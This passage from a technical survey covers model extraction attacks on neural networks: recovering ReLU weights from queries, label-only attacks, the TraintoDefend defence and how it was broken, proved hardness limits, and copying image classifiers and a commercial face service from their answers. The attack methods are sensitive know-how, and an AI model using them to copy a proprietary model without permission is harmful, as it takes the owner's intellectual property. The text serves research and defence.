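Before Jagielski and colleagues, comparable attacks required a power measurement on the chip or access to the network's gradients (the exact slopes of its output). Their attack used only inputs and outputs, but it was imprecise. When Carlini and colleagues tested it on the 100,480-parameter network, which recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, some weights were wrong by almost 0.3. Their own attack got every weight of that network to within about a billionth, and the copy's output was off by at most about $3\times10^{-8}$. They had less success with deeper networks, the deepest of which had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters.

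The largest result in the table, at 1.2 million parameters, covers only the recovery of signs, because Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every signature. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined the two halves of the attack in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* and found that recovering the signatures was the hard part. In larger networks, finding signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time. They recovered a whole MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, they gave the attack the first three layers, and in 36 hours it found 6 of the 16 units in the fourth.

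They also found that the vote on a doubtful sign can stay wrong however many critical points the attacker adds. This can happen when two units in a layer have similar weights, because a shift that moves one also moves the other. In many of their networks, the number of correct signs stopped rising after about 25 points per unit.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (*Navigating the Deep*, 2025; EUROCRYPT 2026) explained why the attack stalled after three layers. One reason is that the attacker may have too few equations to solve for a unit's weights. If only two units are active in the second layer around some input but three are active in the third, the attacker can vary the third layer's outputs in only two independent ways. That isn't enough to determine the three weights connecting those units to a fourth-layer unit. In one network, this problem left only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical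 points usable. By combining pairs of critical points, Liu and colleagues could use at least 90% of them.

The other reason is that a unit from a deeper layer can look like one from the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues filtered out many of these by checking where each unit's critical surface bends. A surface bends wherever a unit in an earlier layer switches, so a bend where no known unit switches means that at least one unrecovered layer lies between the known layers and the unit's own.

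Their headline result is the recovery of "at least eight layers", but for that test they attacked each layer separately and supplied all the earlier layers in perfect form. They then ran the complete attack, starting from nothing, on three networks with eight hidden layers:

| Training data | Units per hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 25,000 | 930 million | 19.5 hours | All layers, with gaps |
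| MNIST | 8 | 6,800 | 300 million | 1.8 hours | All layers, with gaps |
| MNIST | 16 | 14,500 | | | Stopped at layer 7 |

The first two copies contain 99.9% and 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output. Those percentages overstate how good the copies are, because 98% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 network are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, and a single missing weight in a later layer can affect many inputs. On about a quarter of the inputs tested, the output depended on a weight that the attack had missed. On the rest, the copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the original for CIFAR-10 and 0.003% for MNIST. Liu and colleagues drew these inputs at random, with values between −1,000 and 1,000, while pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. The results therefore don't measure how well the copies agree with the originals on photographs or digits.

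More queries would close the gaps that come from bad luck in the search, but this kind of attack can never close the others. If all of a unit's critical points lie where some unit in the previous layer is off, the attacker can't observe the weight between the two, and the copy will be wrong on any inputs where both units are active. One such weight in the MNIST network affected 11% of the inputs. Doubling the number of critical points hardly improved that network's coverage.

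At Amazon's 2016 price, 930 million queries would cost about $93,000, and the CIFAR-10 network has only 64 hidden units.

### Attacks that see only labels

A label stays constant until it changes to another, so an attacker who gets only labels has no slope to measure. Researchers had therefore considered withholding the scores a defence against such attacks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to overcome this defence, for networks with a single output and two possible labels. Their attack took several hours on one processor core for networks with up to 100,000 parameters. However, the number of queries doubles with each hidden unit, and the computation grows even faster. A network with a large input can have many weights but few hidden units, which helps explain how the attack could handle so many parameters.

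Label-only attacks use the decision boundary, which an attacker can locate by repeated halving, as with linear classifiers. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a unit's critical surface. With three inputs, it resembles a folded sheet of paper. Each crease is a straight line, and a crease made by a first-layer unit lies in the plane formed by that unit's critical points. Because many planes contain the same line, the attacker needs two different creases from the same unit to determine the plane. The direction perpendicular to the plane then gives the unit's weights.

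In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024, presented at EUROCRYPT 2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues built an attack on this principle. The attacker collects many creases, groups them by unit, recovers each unit's signature and then its sign, and moves on to the next layer. To find the sign, the attacker starts at a crease and walks along the decision boundary, once on each side of the unit's surface, until a unit in a later layer switches. An active unit has more influence on later layers, so the walk tends to be shorter on the active side. The attacker takes a vote over 100 to 1,000 creases for each unit. The researchers argued that the attack needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time.

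Labels determine less about a network than raw outputs do. Doubling all the logits, for example, changes the confidence scores but not the labels, so even the best possible copy built from labels alone may not reproduce the victim's scores.

### The dispute over polynomial cost

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) object in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the argument assumes an attacker can find critical points for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. Some units hardly ever switch on or off. For example, a second-layer unit might compute $2h_1+3h_2+1$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are outputs of the first layer. Neither output can be negative, so the sum is always at least 1, and the unit never switches off and has no critical points.

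A unit that is always off never affects the output, so leaving it out does no harm. But an always-active unit contributes to every later layer, and Ito and colleagues show that leaving it out causes errors that can stop the attack. In trained networks with high accuracy, they also found units that switched so rarely that the number of queries needed to observe a switch grew exponentially with depth. Other researchers had noticed such units and treated them as a minor problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active units in their trained networks, and Liu and colleagues argued that an attacker with raw outputs can absorb them into the final layer.

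In cross-layer extraction, Ito and colleagues' remedy, the attacker looks for the missing weights one layer later. Suppose a third-layer unit gives the always-active unit a weight of 4. The always-active unit then contributes $8h_1+12h_2+4$ to its input, so the third-layer unit's critical points depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the ratio 2 to 3. Unlike the always-active unit, the third-layer unit switches, so the attacker can measure its critical surface and recover the combined effect of both layers.

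The resulting copy treats some units as permanently on or off. It is wrong if one of them ever switches, so it isn't guaranteed to match the victim on every input. But if a unit switches on only one input in $10^{15}$, nobody is likely to notice the difference. The objection therefore refutes the claim that exact recovery always takes polynomial time, but a nearly perfect copy may still be possible with manageable effort. The units it concerns occur in ordinary trained networks. The next section covers theorems about networks deliberately built to be hard to copy.

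Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that when Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues tested their sign recovery on trained networks, their program read the networks' internal values instead of relying on labels alone. In a later version of their work, Carlini and colleagues carried out the full attack using only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

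For small networks, Ito and colleagues then replaced the walk along the boundary with a calculation on creases that the attacker has already collected, so finding the signs usually takes no extra queries. The calculation measures the angle between the unit's recovered weights and the direction of each of the two flat pieces that meet at a crease. This angle varies more from crease to crease on the unit's active side, which reveals the sign. With 50 creases per unit, the method found the correct sign for 506 of 510 units in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

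The full attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but we don't know their fidelity on real images.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, had much less success with CIFAR-10. They recovered as many weight directions as they could, then trained the rest of the copy on the victim's labels. Their two copies agreed with their victims on only 56% and 58% of inputs, even though the program could read the victim's gradients, hidden values and some of its weights. On small artificial networks, they reached 99% agreement or more. They also found there that a copy could agree with its victim on nearly all inputs even when many of its signs were wrong, so high agreement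 on labels is weak evidence that an attacker has recovered the weights.

### Other kinds of networks

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the ReLU was the only assumption fundamental to their attack. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no kink, or abrupt change of slope, for the attack to find. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need one. Many smooth functions are almost straight except in a narrow zone. An attacker can compare the straight parts on either side and use higher derivatives (the rate at which the slope changes, and so on) to study the zone between them. The method works on the sigmoid, as well as on GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU common in modern networks. For several of these functions, the signatures were easier to recover than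 with ReLUs. The attack can also identify which function the network uses, so keeping the function secret offers little protection.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers other activation functions, including the step function and the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of a zero slope on its inactive side. It demonstrates attacks that use raw outputs and attacks that use only labels.

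Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Such a network is equivalent to a fully connected network with many repeated weights and zeros, but an attack that ignores the repetition wastes effort by recovering the same weights repeatedly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) grouped their measurements by shared set of weights instead of by unit. From labels alone, they recovered networks up to the size of LeNet-5, a classic digit recogniser, with a worst-case relative error of about 0.0005%.

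Many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first label-only attack on these networks. It also introduces a faster way to sort creases by unit, the step that had made the polynomial-time attack very slow in practice. The older method compares creases in pairs, so doubling the number of creases quadruples the time it takes, whereas the new method's average time only doubles.

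The early attacks also required the attacker to know the number of layers and their widths. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes this requirement, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does so for convolutional networks, whatever kind of answer the service returns.

### A defence built into training

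In 2025, Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, the first defence designed for these attacks. The owner trains the network with an added penalty on differences between the weights of selected units in a layer, usually the first. Units with similar weights should switch on or off at almost the same inputs. A measured slope change would then mix the weights of two units, and the attacker couldn't separate them. Existing attacks failed to copy the protected networks within 48 hours.

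Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the defence worked for a different reason and was easy to overcome. They tested six protected MNIST networks with hidden layers of 8 to 64 units. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, none of the hundreds of thousands of probes around critical points switched two first-layer units at once, so the attacker was still measuring each unit separately.

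The attack failed afterwards, when it sorted its measurements by unit. For 784 inputs, the old rule assigned two measurements to the same unit if about ten of their weight ratios matched. In the protected networks, measurements from different units often matched on ten ratios, so the attack merged them. In the widest network, it grouped all 64 units together.

Wu and colleagues changed the rule to find a single scale factor that makes all the weights match, and then check that the same factor fits the bias. This raised the recovery of first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 0.00002%. They tested only the first layer, so they did not show that an attacker could copy the whole network. But the defence was supposed to stop the attack at that layer, and it slowed down only attackers who didn't know about it.

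### Conditions that remain

These attacks still depend on high numerical precision. Suppose the output is about 1, the slope changes by 1, and the attacker uses a step of 0.00001. The attacker must then measure a change of 0.00001 in the output. 64-bit numbers near 1 are about $2\times10^{-16}$ apart, so the attacker can measure the change to about ten digits. With 32-bit numbers, the spacing is about $10^{-7}$, and the measurement is off by around 1%. With 16-bit numbers, the spacing is about 0.001, and the change is lost to rounding.

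A larger step makes the change easier to see but may cross several critical surfaces at once. In Wu and colleagues' widest network, a step of 0.001 switched more than one first-layer unit in 3.4% of probes. Larger steps can still work, though. Wu and colleagues describe an attack by Noman and colleagues that overcame the rounding of outputs by measuring slopes over longer distances. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) used all of a network's outputs together instead of one and got better estimates at 64-, 32- and 16-bit precision. But errors in one layer carry over into the next, and Liu and colleagues name numerical precision as the main limit on their complete attack.

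The attacker must also be free to send any real numbers as input, including meaningless ones. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, doesn't allow a step of 0.00001. The networks are also small. With eight hidden layers, the complete attacks succeeded only on networks with eight units per layer, and the one on 16 units per layer failed. Wider layers make it less likely that a deeper unit is mistaken for one in the layer under attack, but they make the computation much slower.

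Today's large language models meet none of these conditions. Their input is text divided into tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker can swap one token for another but can't change the input by a tiny amount. The models have billions of weights and usually calculate with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and services mostly return text, sometimes with a few probabilities. Their attention layers also multiply values calculated from the input by one another, so the output isn't linear between one switch and the next. Nobody has a method for recovering such a model layer by layer from the input side, although researchers have recovered the last layer of some commercial language models with a different kind of attack.

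## Proved limits on what queries can reveal

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. However, researchers have proved that for some networks every attack needs an impractical number of queries or amount of computation, and that efficient attacks exist for others.

### A network that is zero almost everywhere

Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that nobody can copy exactly without a huge number of queries. The basic part is a group of three ReLU units that read the same input feature $x$:

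$$T(x)=\frac{2}{b-a}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)\right].$$

This function is a triangular bump. It rises from 0 at $a$ to 1 at the midpoint, falls back to 0 at $b$, and is zero everywhere else. (The published formula lacks the factor of 2 that makes the peak equal 1.) The network computes one bump for each of $k$ features and passes the sum through a final ReLU:

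$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(T_1+\dots+T_k-(k-1)\right).$$

With $k=4$, the output is positive only if the four bumps add up to more than 3. No bump exceeds 1, so all four must be above zero. The network therefore returns zero unless each of the four features lies in its own narrow interval, and together the intervals form a small box in the input space.

Now suppose that each feature can take $p$ values, such as the 256 brightness levels of a pixel, and that each interval contains just one of them. With 256 values, there are $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, possible boxes. Even an attacker who knows everything about the network except the position of its box has to search for the box. A query that misses returns zero and rules out only one box, so in the worst case the attacker needs about 4.3 billion queries. The network has 13 ReLU units, and querying it that many times would cost about $430,000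 at Amazon's 2016 price. Each further feature multiplies the number of queries by 256. In general, a network with $3k$ units in its first layer can require on the order of $p^k$ queries, even if the service returns exact logits.

An attacker who submits a copy that always answers zero still gets almost perfect fidelity, because the copy is wrong on only one input in 4.3 billion. Comparing it with the original on 10,000 random inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their copies, would have about a one in 430,000 chance of revealing the difference. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of functional equivalence, but not high fidelity on random inputs.

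The same trade-off appears with a single ReLU unit. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives an algorithm for learning a unit that is active on a fraction $q$ of normally distributed inputs. When the unit's threshold is known, the number of queries grows with the smaller of $1/q$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker accepts. The query count also includes a term for the number of input features. A rarely active unit takes many queries to find, but the attacker can ignore it if it is active rarely enough.

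### Checking whether two networks are the same

Jagielski and colleagues proved that checking whether a suspected copy is functionally equivalent to the original model is NP-hard, even for a company that has the weights of both. Nobody therefore knows a fast method that always works, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which also underlies Lowd and Meek's result on yes-or-no features. Given the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14, does any subset add up to 19? Let each input $x_i$ be 1 if the subset includes the $i$-th number and 0 if it doesn't, so that the subset's total is $s=3x_1+5x_2+9x_3+14x_4$. Then build a network with a bump around the target:

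$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-18.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-19)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-19.5).$$

The totals are whole numbers, so the output is zero unless $s$ is exactly 19. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives 5 + 14 = 19 and an output of 0.5, so this network differs from one that always returns zero. With a target of 20, no subset has that sum, so the two networks are equivalent. A fast equivalence test would therefore solve every subset-sum problem. The number of subsets to check grows from 16 for four numbers to about $10^{18}$ for 60.

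This construction depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. If fractions are allowed, it is easy to reach 20. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) studies networks that accept any real numbers, and proves that a fast algorithm can determine whether a network with one hidden layer computes a single linear function. This also gives a fast equivalence test, because subtracting one such network from another produces a third network with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is NP-hard again. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking whether two networks always agree to within a given tolerance is, in general, just as hard.

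Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a fast test for some networks with two hidden layers. The first layer must be no wider than the input, and the weights must be generic, meaning they have no exact coincidences such as two units sharing a critical surface. Without either condition, the problem becomes hard. The researchers also calculated how often the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling in networks that meet the width condition. With ten units in each hidden layer, it does so for between 99.0% and 99.5% of possible weight settings.

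An attacker can make an exact copy without running an equivalence test. The hardness result rules out only a fast general way to confirm that the copy is exact, even for someone who has both sets of weights.

### Learning from noisy averages

The hidden box prevents exact copying, but a copy can still have high fidelity. For deep networks with random weights, a large class of learning methods can't achieve even good fidelity.

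The class consists of statistical query algorithms. Each statistical query returns the average of some quantity over many inputs and their labels, and this average may be off by a small tolerance $\tau$. The learner never uses an individual answer from the victim. Many common training methods are of this type or close to it, including versions of gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights according to its average error on a batch of examples.

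Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, considered networks whose inputs are lists of 1s and −1s and whose units output only the sign of their weighted sum. They showed that each random layer makes two different inputs look less alike. If the inputs have correlation $c$ before a layer, their expected correlation after it is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c)$. Two inputs that match in 95% of their entries start with a correlation of 0.9. In a very wide network, it then falls as follows:

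| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.015 |

After enough layers, the label of one input reveals almost nothing about the label of a similar one. Any fixed guess at the network's function then agrees with almost every random network about half the time. The averages that the learner asks for differ from zero by less than the tolerance $\tau$, so the learner can't tell one network from another. Das and colleagues proved that the number of queries multiplied by $1/\tau^2$ must grow exponentially with depth. Since estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, a learner of this type needs exponentially many examples.

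Das and colleagues could only conjecture the same result for ReLU networks. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wider range of activation functions. It also shows that a constant fraction of random networks are hard to learn, whereas the original theorem established only that some are.

Das and colleagues also trained copies of random networks with 2 to 20 layers of 50 units. Each copy had at least as many layers as the original and learned from 10 million labelled inputs. The copies of shallow networks separated the two classes almost perfectly, but performance fell to chance as depth increased. With sigmoid units, the drop was sudden. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the copies scored 0.95 at 11 layers and about 0.5 beyond that. Doubling the width of the copies made no significant difference.

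### When the attacker may choose every query

Attacks that look for critical points compare individual answers at carefully chosen inputs, so they aren't statistical query algorithms and the bound on noisy averages doesn't apply to them. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved that if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no polynomial-time attack, including these, can copy every ReLU network above a certain fixed depth, even approximately. This is true even if the attacker can query any real-valued input and gets exact outputs.

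The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design so that nobody without the secret key can distinguish their outputs from random ones, even if they choose the inputs. Some of these functions are simple enough for a ReLU network of fixed depth to compute, with the key built into its weights. An attacker with an accurate copy could predict outputs they had never seen, which would break the cryptography.

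Pseudorandom functions take only zeros and ones as input, but an attacker can send a ReLU network any real numbers and look for kinks in its output. Chen and colleagues adapted a construction by Daniely and Vardi that converts each input number to 0 or 1 according to its sign. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so the conversion is unreliable in a narrow zone around zero. A second part of the network detects inputs in this zone and forces the output towards zero. The attacker therefore learns nothing from real-valued queries that they couldn't learn from queries of zeros and ones.

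The attacker lacks information about the hidden box until a query hits it. A modest number of answers from a pseudorandom function may contain enough information to identify the key, but extracting it would take too much computation. Chen and colleagues left open exactly how many layers a network needs for this computational hardness. An efficient algorithm already existed for approximating any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries.

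### Extraction as active learning

Chandrasekaran and colleagues connected model extraction with active learning, which studies how to learn from few labels by choosing which examples to have labelled. In one version, called query synthesis, the learner can make up its own examples. If such a learner can find any function in a known class to within error $\varepsilon$ using $n$ queries, then an attacker can copy any model in that class with the same error bound and number of queries. The proof is that the attacker can run the learner with the victim model as the labeller.

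Attackers can use decades of existing theorems about learning from queries. The simplest example is a classifier with one feature that switches labels at some threshold between 0 and 1. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only about ten queries if each query halves the remaining interval. An older algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour can also extract decision trees with yes-or-no features. It uses only labels, and the number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$.

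The connection to active learning doesn't make deep networks easy to copy, because the attacker has to know the class of model, and the class has to be one that an algorithm can learn efficiently. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) uses the connection to question published successes. Some extraction papers report copying complex models with one or two thousand queries, while research on active learning reports much weaker results with that many. The paper argues that much of the apparent success comes from data the attackers already had, rather than from the victim model's answers.

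### Exact recovery with two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, proved that exact copying is efficient for a large class of networks. Their three layers are two hidden layers of ReLU units and an output layer. The attacker sees exact outputs but doesn't need to know how many units there are. The algorithm has four steps:

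1. Search along one input axis for critical points and work out the flat surface through each one. Every first-layer unit's surface crosses the axis, so the list includes all of them, along with some surfaces from the second layer.
2. Remove the second-layer surfaces, which bend where they meet a first-layer one. The attacker extends each surface straight past the others and checks whether the network still has a kink there.
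3. Find the sign of each first-layer unit. From one of the unit's critical points, the attacker moves both ways in a direction that changes only this unit's sum. The output changes only on the active side.
4. Use the recovered first layer to choose inputs that produce any desired values for the second layer. The attacker then solves the rest as a network with one hidden layer.

The last step avoids searching through all combinations of signs, which slowed down the attack by Carlini and colleagues. A wrong sign changes a unit's output only by a linear function, so the attacker can leave the signs unresolved and correct all the errors with one linear term.

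The theorem depends on two conditions that together exclude the hard networks. The first layer can't be wider than the input, which makes the directions in step 3 possible, and the second layer must respond to every small change in the first layer's outputs. The box network fails the second condition because it is flat almost everywhere, and the pseudorandom network fails it because its output stays constant while the signs of the inputs stay the same. Daniely and Granot proved that most randomly chosen second layers meet this condition if they have at least 3.5 times as many units as the first. Neither condition is necessary for networks with one hidden layer, because each unit's critical surface extends across the whole input space and no later ReLU can hide it.

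The weights must also be in general position, which excludes coincidences such as two units with parallel surfaces. Adding random noise of at most $2^{-d}$ to each weight, where $d$ is the number of inputs, is almost certain to achieve this. With 100 inputs, that noise is at most about $10^{-30}$, which is too small to change a weight near 1 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The proof assumes that the calculation can use as many digits as it needs, and Daniely and Granot acknowledge that rounding could spoil the reconstruction in practice.

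*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) proves that queries can produce an approximate copy of some deeper networks, with a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs. These networks use powers of their inputs, such as squares, instead of ReLUs, and their output is a convex function of the input, meaning that it never curves downwards. They can't contain a hidden box, because a polynomial that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. For a fixed number of layers $L$, the number of queries is polynomial in the width, but the exponent grows roughly as $L^2$, so the guarantee quickly becomes impractical for deep networks. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) notes that there are also positive theorems for language models with a particular low-rank structure.

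### Networks produced by training

The hardness theorems show that no efficient attack works on every network. They don't establish how common the hard networks are among those that people train and deploy. Training changes weights to reduce errors on the training data, and creating a box that contains none of that data wouldn't reduce those errors. But an owner could add one deliberately. Thirteen extra units could make an image classifier respond differently to one combination of four pixel values, and a copy made from queries would almost certainly lack that response.

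Ito and colleagues found that some trained networks contain units that almost never switch, and these units are a milder version of the hidden box.

The theorem about random networks is even less informative about trained ones. It relies on similar inputs receiving unrelated labels, whereas a useful image classifier must usually give similar photographs the same label. The victim also learned its task from a limited number of examples, usually by gradient descent, so the task can't be as hard to learn as a deep random function. An attacker with similar data can therefore hope to match the victim's accuracy, but this argument doesn't guarantee that the copy will make the same mistakes.

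## Image classifiers trained on a victim's answers

In most attacks on image classifiers, the attacker collects pictures, sends them to the victim and trains a new network on the answers, without trying to recover the victim's weights. This works on networks far too large for the methods of the previous sections, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim computes its answers. But the copy may not agree with the victim on inputs unlike those pictures, so how closely it matches depends heavily on which pictures the attacker sends.

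Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) developed an early form of the attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker needs a small set of pictures of the kind the victim was built for. The attacker gets the victim's labels for these pictures and trains a first copy, then alters each picture slightly in the direction that changes the copy's answer fastest. This moves the picture towards the copy's decision boundary, and the attacker asks the victim to label the result. After a few rounds, the copy's boundary should be closer to the victim's. Papernot and colleagues wanted to use the copy to make adversarial examples that would also fool the victim, so they cared more about the position of the boundary than about accuracy. The early victims were fairly small networks.

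### Copying with unrelated photographs

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried the attack on larger networks with an attacker who knows much less. This attacker has none of the victim's data and doesn't know its architecture or even what its classes mean. The basic version has three steps:

1. Take a large public collection of photographs. The main experiments used ImageNet, with 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 everyday categories.
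2. Send the victim 60,000 of them, chosen at random, and record the full list of scores for each.
3. Take a network that someone has already trained on ImageNet, and train it further to reproduce those scores.

The four victims recognised general objects, bird species, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease in retina scans. Each was a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, which the researchers had also started from ImageNet training. The table gives the accuracy of each victim and its copies on the victim's own test images:

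| Victim's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim | Copy from random ImageNet pictures | Copy from the victim's training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| 5 grades of retina scan | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 54.3% |

The last column is a reference point, since an attacker would rarely have those pictures. The 6,000 bird pictures were hardly better than the ImageNet ones, perhaps because there were so few. Copies trained on a second public collection, 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, scored within about three and a half points of the copies trained on ImageNet.

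A network can learn about birds from a picture of a chair because the bird classifier has to divide its probability among 200 species whatever the image shows. It might give the chair 0.2 for a heron and almost nothing for a wren. Those numbers contain some information about which shapes and textures the victim associates with each species. The copy can already detect shapes and textures because of its ImageNet training, so it only has to learn the associations. Orekondy and colleagues found that many of the answers in the transfer set made no sense to a human. For example, the object classifier had assigned ImageNet pictures to the class "Homer Simpson", although none of them showed him. But the copies did well when later tested on real members of such classes, and some of their mistakes were understandable, such as confusing one cartoon character with another.

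All these figures are task accuracies. The paper doesn't report fidelity for these copies, and the accuracies only loosely limit how often a copy and its victim could agree. The bird classifier is right on 76.5% of test images and its copy on 68.0%, so both must be right on at least 44.5%, which is the lowest possible fidelity. Fidelity could be as high as 91.5% if the copy is right only where the victim is right and they make the same mistakes wherever both are wrong. For the retina scans, the range is from 5.8% to 89.6%.

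The ratio of the two accuracies also makes the retina result look better than it is. The copy has 82% of its victim's accuracy, but the test set contains equal numbers of the five grades, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 20%. The victim scores 38.1 percentage points above that level and the copy scores 27.7 above it, which is 73% of the victim's margin.

### Choosing which pictures to send

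A random sample wastes queries. Orekondy and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive version, in which the attacker learns during the attack which categories of picture are worth sending. The attacker's collection has its own category labels (ImageNet's, say), which need not match the victim's classes. Each category $z$ has a preference $H(z)$, and a softmax turns the preferences into the probabilities $\pi(z)$ of picking each category. After sending a picture from category $z$ and computing a reward $r$ from the answer, the attacker updates the preference:

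$$H(z)\leftarrow H(z)+\alpha\,(r-\bar r)\,(1-\pi(z)),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average recent reward and $\alpha$ is a step size that shrinks as the attacker draws the category more often. The other categories move the opposite way, each by $\alpha(r-\bar r)$ times its own probability. (The paper prints this second change with a plus sign, apparently a slip.) Suppose there are three equally likely categories, birds, furniture and cars. A bird picture earns 0.9 when the average is 0.5, and $\alpha=1$. The preference for birds rises by 0.27 and the others fall by 0.13, so the chance that the next picture shows a bird goes from 33% to 43%. The real experiments arranged hundreds of categories in a tree and made the choice one branch at a time.

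The reward can have three parts:

- Certainty is the victim's highest score minus its second highest. A large gap suggests that the picture resembles something in the victim's training data.
- Diversity is high when the victim gives a class a higher score than it has had recently, which stops the attacker from sending the same kind of picture over and over.
- Loss is the cross-entropy between the victim's scores and the copy's, so it rewards pictures that the copy still gets wrong.

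Rewarding certainty goes against the usual advice. Attackers who copy linear classifiers query the inputs they are least sure about, because these are close to the decision boundary. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a reward for uncertainty, but it did worse because most of the images the victim classified with low confidence were unrelated to its task.

Adaptive selection raised the copies' accuracy by 0.8 points for objects, 1.7 for birds and 3.4 for indoor scenes when ImageNet was the source. It lowered accuracy for retina scans from 47.7% to 44.6%, although the paper describes a consistent improvement. The retina classifier gave high-confidence answers for every picture, whatever it showed, so the reward did little to help the attacker choose pictures.

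The method did far better with a pool of 2.2 million pictures that included the victims' own training images. The bird copy then needed only 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. After 60,000 queries it scored 74.7%, close to the victim's 76.5%. The attacker had learned to pick out pictures that belonged to the victim's task, which helps only if the pool contains such pictures.

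### Less informative answers and a commercial service

Orekondy and colleagues also reduced the information in the object classifier's answers. When they rounded the scores to two decimals, the copy lost about 1% of its accuracy. It kept 96% of its accuracy when trained on only the top five of the 256 scores, and 91% when trained on the top two. With labels alone, it kept between 76% and 84%, depending on the number of queries.

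The copy's architecture mattered less than its size. A ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, an older design, copied each other about equally well. Copies built with the small AlexNet were the worst, and those built with the largest networks were the best. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can choose a large, modern one.

They then copied an unnamed commercial service that estimates characteristics of the faces in a picture. The service returns nothing if there is no face, so they avoided wasting money on unrelated photographs by using two collections of face pictures. They sent up to 30,000 queries, for about $30. The copies reached between 76% and 82% of the service's performance. Larger networks had made better copies of the object classifier, but they had no advantage here.

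Unlike the other tests, this one used test sets that the researchers made themselves, because they had no access to the company's test data. They ran about 5,000 pictures from each collection through the service and checked the answers by hand. Because the test labels began as the victim's own answers, the score is somewhere between accuracy and fidelity. The experiment shows that the procedure works on a live product at its normal price when the attacker knows what the product is for, though the copy was clearly worse than the original.

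### When the copies get worse

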